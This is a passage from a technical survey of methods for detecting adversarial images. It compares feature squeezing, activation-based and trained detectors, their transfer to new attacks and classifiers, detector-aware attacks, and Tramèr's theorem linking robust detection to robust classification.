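#### A later version, with a fairer test

A later version of *HAWKEYE* compares the trained network with an L1 threshold on the same logit differences. Because both use the same squeezed images, this test shows more directly what training adds. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate. The L1 threshold is the one with the best accuracy on the training images.

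| Dataset and attack | Trained network | L1 threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 96.1% / 11.4% | 96.2% / 14.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 61.8% / 38.2% | 57.4% / 35.0% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 93.6% / 7.0% | 100% / 100% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 97.9% / 2.0% | 72.2% / 10.5% |
| ImageNet, CW | 64.4% / 39.2% | 48.7% / 30.3% |

Training made little difference on CIFAR-10 and a large one on ImageNet, where the L1 threshold for FGSM flagged every image. With 1,000 classes, the trained network has many more patterns to learn from, and adding up all the differences may bury the useful ones. (Some entries elsewhere in these tables are impossible, such as a true positive rate of 100.8%, so small gaps deserve little weight.)

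Neither method worked well on CW, although Xu and colleagues had caught nearly all of their CW images with feature squeezing. Their tests used median smoothing and attacks tuned for high confidence, while this test used only colour reduction, with very fine rounding on CIFAR-10.

The later version also includes a simpler detector for use when few adversarial images are available. It fits one Gaussian distribution to the logit differences of clean images and another to those of adversarial images, then picks the more likely distribution for each new image. The two groups often had similar averages, but the adversarial differences varied much more. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 100 or 200 adversarial images were enough for good results. The neural network needed about 1,000 to bring its false positive rate below 5%.

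Detectors trained only on FGSM images usually worked on PGD and CW images from FashionMNIST too, but in one setup the detection rate fell almost to zero.

### Comparing activations before and after squeezing

HAWKEYE still looks only at the classifier's output. In a short poster paper, Jonas and Evans, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, compared the hidden layers as well. Their score is the average cosine distance between the activations of the original image and those of its squeezed copy:

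s(x) = (1/n) Σₗ [1 − cos(fₗ(x), fₗ(g(x)))]

Here fₗ gives the activations of layer l, g is the squeezer, and n is the number of layers. The cosine distance depends only on the angle between two sets of activations, so layers with large activations don't dominate the average.

The squeezed copy is a rough substitute for the original image, which a detector never receives. Even if the classifier gives the input and its squeezed copy the same wrong label, their hidden-layer activations may differ.

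Jonas and Evans tested the idea on FGSM, the attack on which squeezing had done worst. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate below 5%, ordinary squeezing with a median filter detected 12% of 10,000 adversarial images, while the new score detected 98%. The new score needs no adversarial images for training and only one extra pass.

The gain is large, but the test covered only one attack on one classifier, and the FGSM perturbation size of 0.1 was about three times the common 8/255. Jonas and Evans call the results preliminary. Their average gives every layer the same weight. A small trained model could learn which layers matter, as the full Mahalanobis detector does, but it would need adversarial examples to train on.

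### A side-by-side test from 2026

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compare their own detection method with others, including feature squeezing and Mahalanobis scoring. Their method scales each pixel value up to a whole number, rounds it to the nearest prime above or below, depending on a secret setting, and scales it back down. With two decimal places, for instance, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41, because 37 and 41 are the primes on either side of 38. The detector compares the image's neighbours after rounding with its neighbours in the classifier's activations, and an SVM classifies the mismatch as adversarial or not.

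For instance, with two decimal places, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41, because 37 and 41 are the nearest primes below and above 38.

Kaul and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. They prepared the detectors with FGSM and PGD images, then tested them on four other attacks. In a second test, the adversarial images came from a different classifier, FourierNet. In the paper's tables, "MD" is the Mahalanobis detector and "FS" is feature squeezing with a single 2 × 2 median filter. Each cell gives the accuracy in the first test, then in the second.

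| Attack | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | Kaul and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CW, zero margin | 71% / 54% | 90% / 73.5% | 97.5% / 95% |
| Square Attack | 88% / 51% | 94.5% / 77% | 93.5% / 87% |
| Rotation and shifting | 86% / 64% | 92.5% / 74% | 95.5% / 94% |
| Visible patch | 91% / 57% | 89.5% / 72.5% | 95% / 96% |

Feature squeezing beat Mahalanobis scoring in seven of the eight comparisons, but both got much worse in the second test. The false positive rates given here are calculated from the paper's recall and precision, assuming balanced test sets. On CW images, squeezing still caught 91% of attacks in the second test, but its false positive rate rose from about 10% to 44%. The Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate stayed at about 8%, while its detection rate fell from 51% to 17%.

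The jump in false alarms is hard to interpret. If Kaul and colleagues had changed only the adversarial images, the clean ones should have scored as before. They may have run squeezing on FourierNet itself with the old threshold, but this isn't clear from the paper.

The comparison also doesn't quite test how well the two older detectors transfer to new attacks, because feature squeezing does not learn from adversarial images and the paper describes a Mahalanobis detector fitted on clean data, without Lee and colleagues' trained layer weights. The closest thing to a trained activation detector in the table is Kaul and colleagues' own SVM, which also uses the rounded image.

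Feature squeezing was the fastest method in the paper's timings, at 0.005 seconds per image, compared with 0.120 for the paper's own method and 0.141 for Mahalanobis scoring. One extra pass through a small classifier evidently takes little time, even if a detector that only reads activations needs less computation.

Other results in the paper suggest that the older detectors were not always set up well. Squeezing was 67.8% accurate on patch attacks in the main tests but 89.5% accurate here, and exposure to FGSM and PGD images can't explain the difference. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every image, clean or adversarial, although its threshold was supposed to flag 15% of clean ones.

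## Does a trained detector work on new attacks and new classifiers?

A trained detector learns whatever separates the clean images from the adversarial images in its training set. That could be a general side effect of fooling the classifier or a pattern left by the one algorithm that made the training images. Using either one lowers the training loss, so training doesn't steer the detector toward the general one. This is the main weakness of training on labelled attacks, because attackers can use an algorithm that the defender has never seen.

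### Attacks have recognisable habits

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 to identify which attack, if any, had been used on an image. The six classes were PGD, DeepFool, the L2 and L∞ versions of CW, a small adversarial patch, and no attack. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy was 57.5% from the image alone and 94.2% when it also received the exact perturbation.

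A defender never has the exact perturbation, so Souri and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the clean image, then estimated the perturbation by subtracting the reconstruction from the input. With this estimate, the attack classifier was again 94.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, and 85.5% accurate on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, the classifier recognised 99.9% of PGD images but only 57.7% of L∞ CW images. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, pursued the same idea as a way to trace attacks to whoever made them.

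The attacks also disturb different parts of the classifier. Souri and colleagues measured which filters had unusually large loss gradients on attacked images. For PGD, L2 CW and the patch, these were mostly in the final layers, while for DeepFool they were in earlier ones. A detector trained on PGD images at a late layer might therefore be badly placed to catch DeepFool. (Metzen's detector points the other way, since it caught DeepFool best from a later layer.)

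The attacks clearly have distinctive patterns that a detector could learn, but this doesn't show that detectors rely on them. If they do, that would help explain why Metzen's detectors transferred well between some attacks and poorly between others.

### Detection as an open-set problem

*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, 2022) argues that detection is an open-set problem, meaning that test inputs can come from groups absent from training. A defender can specify what an attacker may do, such as change each pixel value by at most 8/255, but many different attacks fit within that limit. Most detectors are nevertheless trained only to separate clean images from a few known attacks, which biases them towards those attacks.

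In the earlier Gaussian example, a linear detector trained on an attack that raised one activation did far worse than guessing on an attack that lowered it.

Drenkow and colleagues propose an alternative that uses only clean images for calibration. It multiplies the classifier's activations by many random matrices, projecting them into random subspaces, and checks whether the projections are consistent with one another. The projections should be more consistent for clean images than for adversarial ones. Drenkow and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98, compared with 0.30 to 0.79 for competing detectors.

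The open-set argument identifies a real risk but doesn't establish how large it is. Attacks within the same budget all have to move an image across a class boundary, and most follow the same classifier's gradients, so they may well share side effects. Experiments are needed to measure how much they share.

To test whether a detector works on a new attack, an experiment has to keep that attack out of the training set, and not all experiments do. *NeuroTrace* describes its detector trained on a mixture of attacks as having "multi-attack robustness" and does not count the result as evidence about unseen attacks. It tests those separately by training on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and testing on attacks that don't, and then doing the reverse.

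### When training on the attack doesn't help

A detector can also fail on a strong attack that it was trained on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Metzen's detector and attached it after the first residual block of a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 91.5% accuracy. It caught about 99% of images from the simple attacks FGSM and JSMA. They then tried their own CW attack, without using any knowledge of the detector. The best detector they could train on CW images caught 81% of them and flagged 28% of clean images.

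That works out at 76.5% accuracy on a balanced test set. Carlini and Wagner say they trained Metzen's detector in the same way as another detector, which they had trained on CW images, so it had apparently seen the attack too. They also found the training difficult and very sensitive to the settings, and tried several optimisers and starting points.

Two other trained detectors did no better. One was a network that looked for tampering in the image itself. When trained and tested on CW, it was 98% accurate on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it needed a false positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks. The other was Li and Li's cascade of SVMs, whose first stage caught 56% of CW images on CIFAR-10 and flagged 40% of clean ones. (The paper gives a false positive rate of 98% for the whole cascade, but it describes a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does. Li and Li's accepts an image if any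 stage does, so that figure may not apply to their design.)

These results are not failures to transfer. If a detector trained on FGSM misses CW images but one trained on CW catches them, the activations contain a usable trace of the CW attack, and the first detector learned the wrong trace. Adding CW images to its training set would let it detect them. If the detector trained on CW also misses them, more examples of the same kind probably won't help, and the builder needs a different layer or a different detector model.

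A detector on a different layer might have caught Carlini and Wagner's images. They barely cross the class boundary, as DeepFool's do, and in Metzen's own experiments a later layer worked better for detecting DeepFool. Gorbett and Blanchard's linear SVM on the penultimate layer later reached an AUROC of 0.991 on zero-margin CW images from CIFAR-10. The two results aren't directly comparable because the classifiers and attack settings were different. Still, the retest shows only that a 99% detection rate on FGSM is little evidence that a detector will catch stronger attacks, not that CW images are undetectable in general.

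### How much accuracy do detectors lose on a new attack?

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on the attacks they were trained on and on others. The adversarial images came from the FGSM, PGD and CW attacks and from DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. One detector, HSGL, records which of the classifier's units are switched on for each image and compares these patterns between images. Its accuracy was between 98.1% and 98.9% on the attack it was trained on, and averaged between 84.4% and 85.7% on the others, depending on the training attack.

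Yang and colleagues' own detector lost less. It ignores the classifier and computes 51 statistics of the image, such as how much of its detail is very fine and which way its edges run. A small set of decision trees then classifies the statistics. Accuracy was at least 99.5% on familiar attacks and averaged 92.4% to 98.1% on others. (All of these averages include a mixed test set in which some of the images come from the training attack.)

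The decision trees' average AUROC stayed above 0.99 even where their accuracy fell to 92.4%. The new adversarial images still scored higher than nearly all clean ones, but many fell below the threshold chosen for the old attack. A lower threshold would have caught more of them with few extra false alarms. HSGL's accuracy also fell, but its AUROC dropped to around 0.84, so a new threshold would not have restored its accuracy.

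#### A detector that reads a vision-language model

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a larger transfer test in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). Their detector, which protects CLIP-style models, measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other subjects. It reduces the match scores to 43 numbers, some of which describe how the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A neural network with three hidden layers then uses these numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

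The detector was trained on PGD images and tested on four other attacks, using three datasets and three image encoders. The AUROC was between 0.901 and 0.998 in all 36 tests. The table gives the average AUROC for each attack, calculated from the individual results. The last column shows the results of using only the model's highest class probability as the score.

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Confidence alone |
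|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.939 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.873 |
| CW | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.781 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.853 |

Detectors trained on PGD transferred best to the attacks most like PGD. AutoAttack begins with a version of PGD, and on Tiny ImageNet the experimenters replaced it with a simpler 20-step attack. MI-FGSM is also a repeated gradient attack, with momentum added. Detection dropped most on Flow, which is least like PGD because it bends the image slightly instead of adding to the pixel values. A clean image outscored an adversarial one about 0.4% of the time when the detector was trained on Flow itself, and 7.2% of the time when it was trained on PGD.

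An AUROC of 0.93 on a very different attack is still good, and it counts against the most pessimistic version of the open-set argument. However, the confidence check did better than the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 tests, including all three on CW images from Tiny ImageNet. The confidence check was also faster, taking 6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. The full detector took about 29 because it runs the image encoder on four versions of each image.

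Kaul and colleagues also found good transfer, with an SVM trained on FGSM and PGD that stayed above 93% accuracy on four other attacks.

#### Sparse features across attacks and datasets

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) distinguishes between a new attack and a new kind of image, two changes that most experiments mix together. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 64 out of 32,768. The experimenters trained one at each of nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images.

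The detector, SAEgis, is simple once the autoencoders exist:

1. Record the features for 800 clean and 100 adversarial images.
2. Pick the 256 features whose activity rises most under attack.
3. For a new image, count how many of those features are active, averaged over the parts of the image.
4. Flag the image if the count is above a threshold that flags 2% of held-out clean images.

The method needs adversarial images only to choose the features, and it has no classifier to train. The baseline was a "dense" detector, which averaged the ordinary activations of clean images and of adversarial images separately, then checked which average a new image's activations were closer to.

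Choosing the features on one attack, SSA-CWA, and testing on another, M-Attack, gave very different results at different layers. These are the shares of adversarial images caught, with SAEgis reading the first block of the vision encoder, the layer that passes image information to the language model, or an average over three layers:

| Images | First vision block | Layer before the language model | Three layers |
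|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NIPS17 (photographs) | 91% | 35% | 99% |
| LLaVA (photographs) | 98% | 58% | 99% |
| Medical images | 83% | 30% | 90% |

The late-layer detector caught between 79% and 95% of M-Attack images when the attack was familiar, but it lost most of that accuracy on a new attack, while the first-block detector still worked well. The researchers suggest that attacks share fine, pixel-level disturbances but shift the model's later, more abstract features in different ways. If that also holds for ordinary classifiers, a detector on the penultimate layer is in the part of the network where detectors transfer worst to new attacks. Results from one vision-language model and a handful of attacks can't settle this, but they are a good reason to test early layers whenever unfamiliar attacks are the main concern.

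The dense detector transferred between attacks equally well once it used the same three layers, so the sparse features made no difference there. They did improve transfer to new kinds of image. When the features and threshold were chosen on one dataset, such as photographs, and tested on another, such as medical scans, the three-layer SAEgis had an average F1 of 94.4%, against 82.2% for the three-layer dense detector.

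False alarms were the main problem on new images. SAEgis, using one layer and the features and threshold from the LLaVA photographs, had a precision of 69.1% when tested on medical images with the SSA-CWA attack. It flagged about 41 of the 100 clean scans, though its threshold was meant to flag 2%. Using three layers cut this to about 13. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by resetting the threshold on its own clean scans, which requires no adversarial images.

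Each test used only 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, and the experimenters picked the layers after comparing them on one of the later test settings. M-Attack and the third attack in the study, FOA-Attack, are closely related, so detecting both is not much stronger evidence than detecting one.

#### Training without adversarial examples

One way to avoid learning an attack's habits is to leave attacks out of the training altogether. U-CAN, the method in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several layers of a frozen classifier and trains it on clean images to recognise the classifier's own classes. Each auxiliary network turns a layer's activations into a vector of length 1, and each class has a learned centre of the same length. If θ_c is the angle between the image's vector and the centre of class c, the loss for an image of class y is

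−ln [ exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{c≠y} exp(s·cos θ_c)) ]

where s is a fixed scale. The margin m makes the angle to the right class count as larger than it is. With a margin of 29°, an image 40° from its centre counts as 69° away, so training has to pull each class into a tighter cluster than ordinary cross-entropy would. An attacked image that crosses from one cluster to another should then be easier to spot at some of the layers.

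An existing detector takes the refined vectors as input. Deep neural rejection, the combination of RBF-kernel SVMs described earlier, worked best. Across 54 combinations of three datasets, three classifiers, three attacks (PGD, CW and AutoAttack) and two budgets, U-CAN raised its average F1 from 78.3% to 90.1%. The best competing method, which uses an autoencoder, scored 88.9%.

A detector that flags every image in a balanced test set gets an F1 score of 66.7%. On the vision transformer, deep neural rejection alone scored almost the same in every test, so it was useless there. U-CAN raised the score to about 96%, and the transformer tests account for more than four fifths of the overall gain. On the two convolutional classifiers, the average gain was only about 3 percentage points, and on ImageNet, where deep neural rejection alone already scored 98% or more, U-CAN lowered the score in all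 12 tests.

Detection still varied by attack when attacks were left out, with an average F1 of 95% on PGD, 88% on CW and 87% on AutoAttack.

The team chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of attack, budget, classifier and dataset, which requires labelled adversarial images from the attack being tested. They did this for all the detectors, so the ranking may be fair. But a defender facing an unknown attack would have to set one threshold in advance and should expect lower scores.

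### Why a detector doesn't fit a new classifier

Owners replace classifiers more often than attackers invent new attack algorithms. A detector that reads activations stops working when the owner replaces the classifier, even if the new one has the same number of activations.

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If you swap two units and the weights that lead out of them, the network computes the same logits. So a network trained from a different random start may have a given feature in a different unit. Unit 17 might respond to wheels in one network and to fur in another, and two networks may not even divide what they learn into the same features.

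Suppose the classifier in the earlier two-dimensional example were retrained and its two activations swapped places. The old detector flags an image if the vertical activation is above 0.5, so it would now be thresholding the activation that separates cats from dogs. It would flag nearly every clean dog image and miss the minimal attack.

### GraphRectify

Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed *GraphRectify*, also from October 2026, to transfer a detector to a new classifier. The detector takes activations from four stages of the classifier, averages them over the image, and uses a projection layer to turn each stage's averages into 128 numbers. A small graph network compares the four sets of numbers, and a readout network turns the result into a score. Based on the stated dimensions, the detector has roughly 225,000 parameters.

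When the classifier changes, the graph network and the readout stay as they are. The builder trains new projection layers and a small "rectifier" for each stage. If v_new is a stage's 128 numbers from the new classifier and v_old the matching numbers from the old one for the same image, the graph network receives

v_new + 0.1 × tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

where R is the rectifier. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't move any number by more than 0.1. The old classifier has to keep running alongside the new one to supply v_old.

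The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes), with three changes of classifier. The experimenters used between 1% and 100% of the training data to adapt the detector, and compared it with an identical detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. All the attacks targeted the detector as well as the classifier, so the AUROCs are lower than in most of the tests above.

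| Change of classifier | Old detector reused as it was | Trained afresh | GraphRectify |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Reusing the old detector unchanged was worse than guessing, with AUROCs far below 0.5. This may be because an attacker who targets a detector with no useful signal can push its scores for adversarial images below those for clean ones. For MobileNetV2, all the projection layers were random because none of its stages matched the old classifier's in size.

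#### How much does the transfer save?

GraphRectify leads a freshly trained detector by 0.037 on average, but only because of SVHN, where GraphRectify averaged 0.938 and the fresh detector 0.819. GraphRectify led by 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and trailed by about 0.027 on STL-10, so the two methods are practically level across those two datasets.

On average, transfer did worse than training a fresh detector when data were scarcest. With 1% of the data, GraphRectify scored 0.764 and the fresh detector 0.789. The fresh detector scored higher on CIFAR-10 at 1% (0.867 against 0.826, with about 420 training images) and on STL-10 at 1%, 5% and 10%. At 1% of STL-10 (91 images), GraphRectify scored 0.564, barely better than chance, while the fresh detector scored 0.727. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that so few images aren't enough to fit the new projections and rectifiers reliably. SVHN was again the exception,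 with GraphRectify at 0.903 and the fresh detector at 0.771 on 1% of the data.

The comparison may also understate how well training a new detector would work in practice. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, each new detector trained for five passes of at most 20 batches, or no more than 100 updates. Its average AUROC stayed at about 0.85 whether it had 5% of the data or all of it. GraphRectify had the same limit, but it built on an old detector that had already been trained for longer. A new detector trained for a few thousand updates might do as well as GraphRectify.

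The gain probably doesn't come from the reused graph network either. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the graph network but removed the rectifiers, the AUROC was 0.819, lower than when they trained a detector from scratch. It was also 0.819 when they kept the rectifiers but replaced the old classifier's activations with zeros. The advantage appears only when the detector also has a second classifier's activations for the same image. The experiments didn't include the natural comparison, a detector trained from scratch on both classifiers' activations. GraphRectify also blocks gradients through the old classifier's activations during training. If it blocked them during the attacks too, the attacker couldn't optimise through that part of the detector, which would make the detector look stronger than it is.

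For now, training a new detector is the better default when a classifier changes. Both a new detector and GraphRectify need adversarial images made against the new classifier, but GraphRectify also has to run two classifiers for every image. GraphRectify is worth trying when the new classifier has a very different design and there are at least a few thousand training images. An owner who changes classifiers often could instead use a detector that reads only the image, such as Yang and colleagues' detector, which needs no new projection layers because it doesn't use the classifier's activations.

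## What if the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks on the classifier alone, but an attacker who knows about the detector can usually fool both. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten early detectors and defeated all of them with attacks that took the detector into account.

A November 2026 test had the same outcome. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran detector-aware attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 against their logistic baseline, a small detector trained on activations. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN or STL-10. Its AUROC was 0.030, 0.083 and 0.370, respectively, so it usually scored adversarial images lower than clean ones. Three untrained scores, including a simplified Mahalanobis distance, caught at most 2.4% of the attacks aimed at them.

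### Why a small detector adds little protection

Gradient attacks work on a classifier because its logits change smoothly with the pixels. The output of a logistic regression or small neural network attached to a hidden layer does too. An attacker who has both models can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the detector's score, just as they can for a logit.

A linear detector on the penultimate layer computes its score as a weighted sum of the same activations that the logits use, so on CIFAR-10 it amounts to an eleventh logit. An ordinary attack already has to raise one wrong logit above nine others, and evading the detector adds one more condition of the same kind. The attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values, which is usually enough to meet the extra condition too.

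In the earlier two-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.5 on the vertical axis caught two attacks because the attacker had no reason to keep the vertical activation low. An attacker who knows about the threshold would try to stay below it. An image that lands at (3, 0.4), for example, fools the classifier and passes the detector.

The training data are part of the problem. An ordinary detector is trained only on adversarial images made without regard to it, so its scores can be badly wrong for images made to fool it.

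Larger detectors have the same problem. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, used whole VGG and ResNet networks as detectors, with the image itself as input. Every detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD attacks on the classifier alone, but detector-aware attacks reduced this to 0.00 in most tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The highest AUROC against detector-aware attacks was about 0.6, for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

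### Training the detector on detector-aware attacks

The main defense is to generate attacks against the detector during training and teach it to flag them. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017, and their retrained detector stayed above 70% accuracy. Later papers report much higher figures, but a detector can overfit to one detector-aware attack as easily as to any other attack. These figures are therefore more convincing if the test attack was stronger than the training attack than if the two were the same.

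#### Hidden layers as a sentence

The detector in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* takes activations from five successive points in a ResNet-34 and converts each set into a vector of 512 numbers. It treats the five vectors as the words of a sentence and classifies them with TextCNN, a small network designed for text. TextCNN slides filters over one to four neighbouring "words" at a time, so it can detect an attack's effect as it builds from layer to layer. The whole detector has about 2 million parameters.

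On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on each of 11 detector-unaware attack settings when trained on the same setting. But it caught only 50.67% of the adversarial images made by a detector-aware version of PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. It caught 93.57% after one round of retraining on such images and 95.74% after five rounds.

The detector was tested on the same attack it was trained on, so these numbers don't show how it would do against a stronger one. The attack also seems fairly weak. Before the retraining, it misled the classifier on only 68% of images, while a PGD attack with the same budget but aimed only at the classifier misled it on 96%. The detector's AUROC was still 0.90 when it was catching only half of the images, so a lower threshold would have caught more. By contrast, Lapid and colleagues' attacks had pushed the AUROC of most of their detectors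 to zero.

A second version of the attack did no better against the retrained detector, which caught at least 98% of the images at every setting that targeted the classifier at all. When the attack targeted only the detector, the detection rate fell to 93%, but the classifier mislabelled only 8% of those images. This version still used PGD with the same budget and number of steps. The tables also don't include the false positive rate.

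#### *Fortify the Guardian*

Lapid and colleagues retrained their detectors for 20 passes through the data, making new detector-aware images for every batch. The average AUROC against detector-aware attacks rose to between 0.98 and 0.99 on all three datasets. At a 5% false positive rate, at most 6% of attacks succeeded against any retrained detector, whereas 97% or more had succeeded against most of the detectors before retraining. The retrained detectors also worked on images made against classifiers they hadn't trained with, usually with an AUROC of 0.99 or higher.

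The test used two detector-aware attacks, the training attack and a close relative from the same 2021 paper. Both had the same budget as in training, 16/255, which is twice the usual size. The test attacks were therefore about as strong as the training attack.

Two further results suggest that stronger attacks might succeed. First, the detectors generally did better as the budget grew, and at some budgets up to 17% of attacks succeeded. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't succeed less often when its budget increases. The attacks in the test must therefore have missed some adversarial images.

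Second, the attacks on the retrained detectors stopped making progress after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally indicate the gradient masking described earlier.

#### Signature-guided training

The verifier in *Learning to Verify* is the retrained copy of the classifier described earlier. Its score for an image is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the original classifier chose)

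If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. Each class has its own threshold.

To make the training attacks harder to recognise, Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave each class an "activation signature", the typical values of up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images misclassified into it. The training attack makes images whose activations also resemble the wrong class's signature, and the verifier learns to give these images their original label. The signatures are used only during training.

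Here the training and test attacks had the same L∞ budget of 8/255, but the test attacks were stronger because they used 80 steps of PGD instead of 7. The test also included attacks that the verifier hadn't trained on. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the verifier caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Dataset | PGD | APGD | AutoAttack, then PGD | CW-style, L2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
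| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 38.6% | 39.0% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 47.0% | 46.9% | 62.0% |

These rates are far lower than the 95% and above in the other two papers, but they are more believable because Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that the attacks stayed within their budgets and reached their target class at least 96% of the time. The detector's score therefore doesn't depend on attacks that failed to fool the classifier.

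The three L∞ columns are nearly identical, probably because all three attacks are forms of PGD or end with it. They are weak evidence that the verifier would catch a different kind of L∞ attack. The L2 attack nearly always passed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not on STL-10, and image size may explain this. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the same size, and on them the L2 budget of 3.0 allows a larger change than the L∞ budget does. On an STL-10 image at its original size of 96 × 96 pixels, a full L∞ change has an L2 length of about 5.2, so the L2 attack could change the image less than the training attack could.

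The retraining accounted for nearly all of the detection performance. In a separate CIFAR-10 run, removing it cut the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010. Removing the signatures raised the AUROC against PGD on both datasets where Vashagh and Razavi-Far made the comparison, from 0.791 to 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.805 to 0.855 on SVHN. The signatures did keep the verifier more accurate on clean images.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

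Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that flagging an adversarial image is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than many people assume, at least if computing time is unlimited.

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which gives each image a label or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

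- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The first condition excludes a system that rejects everything. Now suppose that the system is robust at distance ε on all but a share β of images. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on all but at most the same share β. Given an image x̂, which someone may have altered, the new classifier works like this:

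1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for any image that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

#### The proof

Suppose the system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x, and the attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away.

If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

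If the system rejects x̂, the classifier starts its search. The search can't come up empty, because the clean original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system labels every image that it accepts within ε of x correctly, so the label of x′ is correct too. The new classifier can therefore fail only on images where the original system wasn't robust, which make up a share β. ∎

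Suppose an image had a single brightness value. The clean image's value is 100, and ε is 8. The system labels values from 97 to 103 "cat" and rejects the rest of the range from 92 to 108. An attacker who can change the value by up to 4 chooses 104, which the system rejects. The classifier searches from 100 to 108, finds the accepted values from 100 to 103, and returns "cat".

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one. Tramèr points out that, in general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

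#### The reverse direction

The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 becomes a system that is robust at distance ε if it rejects every image that has a differently labeled image within ε/2 of it. An adversarial image x̂ is within ε of the clean original, so the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust at that distance from the original. If it labels x̂ incorrectly, the two labels differ and the system rejects x̂.

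However, the system also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) extends the converse to systems that must not reject very slightly altered images, and proves that for some simple data no system can achieve a better guarantee than the resulting one.

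#### Why a useless classifier is still informative

Tramèr's classifier requires too much computation for anyone to run. With ε = 8/255, it has to search changes of up to 4 brightness steps in either direction for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. That gives nine options per value, or roughly 10²⁹³¹ images in all. A more efficient search could skip most of them, but it wouldn't be guaranteed to find one that the detector accepts.

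The theorem is informative because the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but that accuracy drops on new images. If nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust with unlimited computing time, a detector that implies such a classifier should be as surprising as the classifier itself.

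This step is a judgement about the state of the field, not part of the proof. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation could produce much more robust classifiers.

### Using the theorem to check a claim

To apply the theorem, one needs the share of images on which a system is robust. Papers rarely report this, but it is at least

100% − classifier's error on clean images − false positive rate − share of attacks missed

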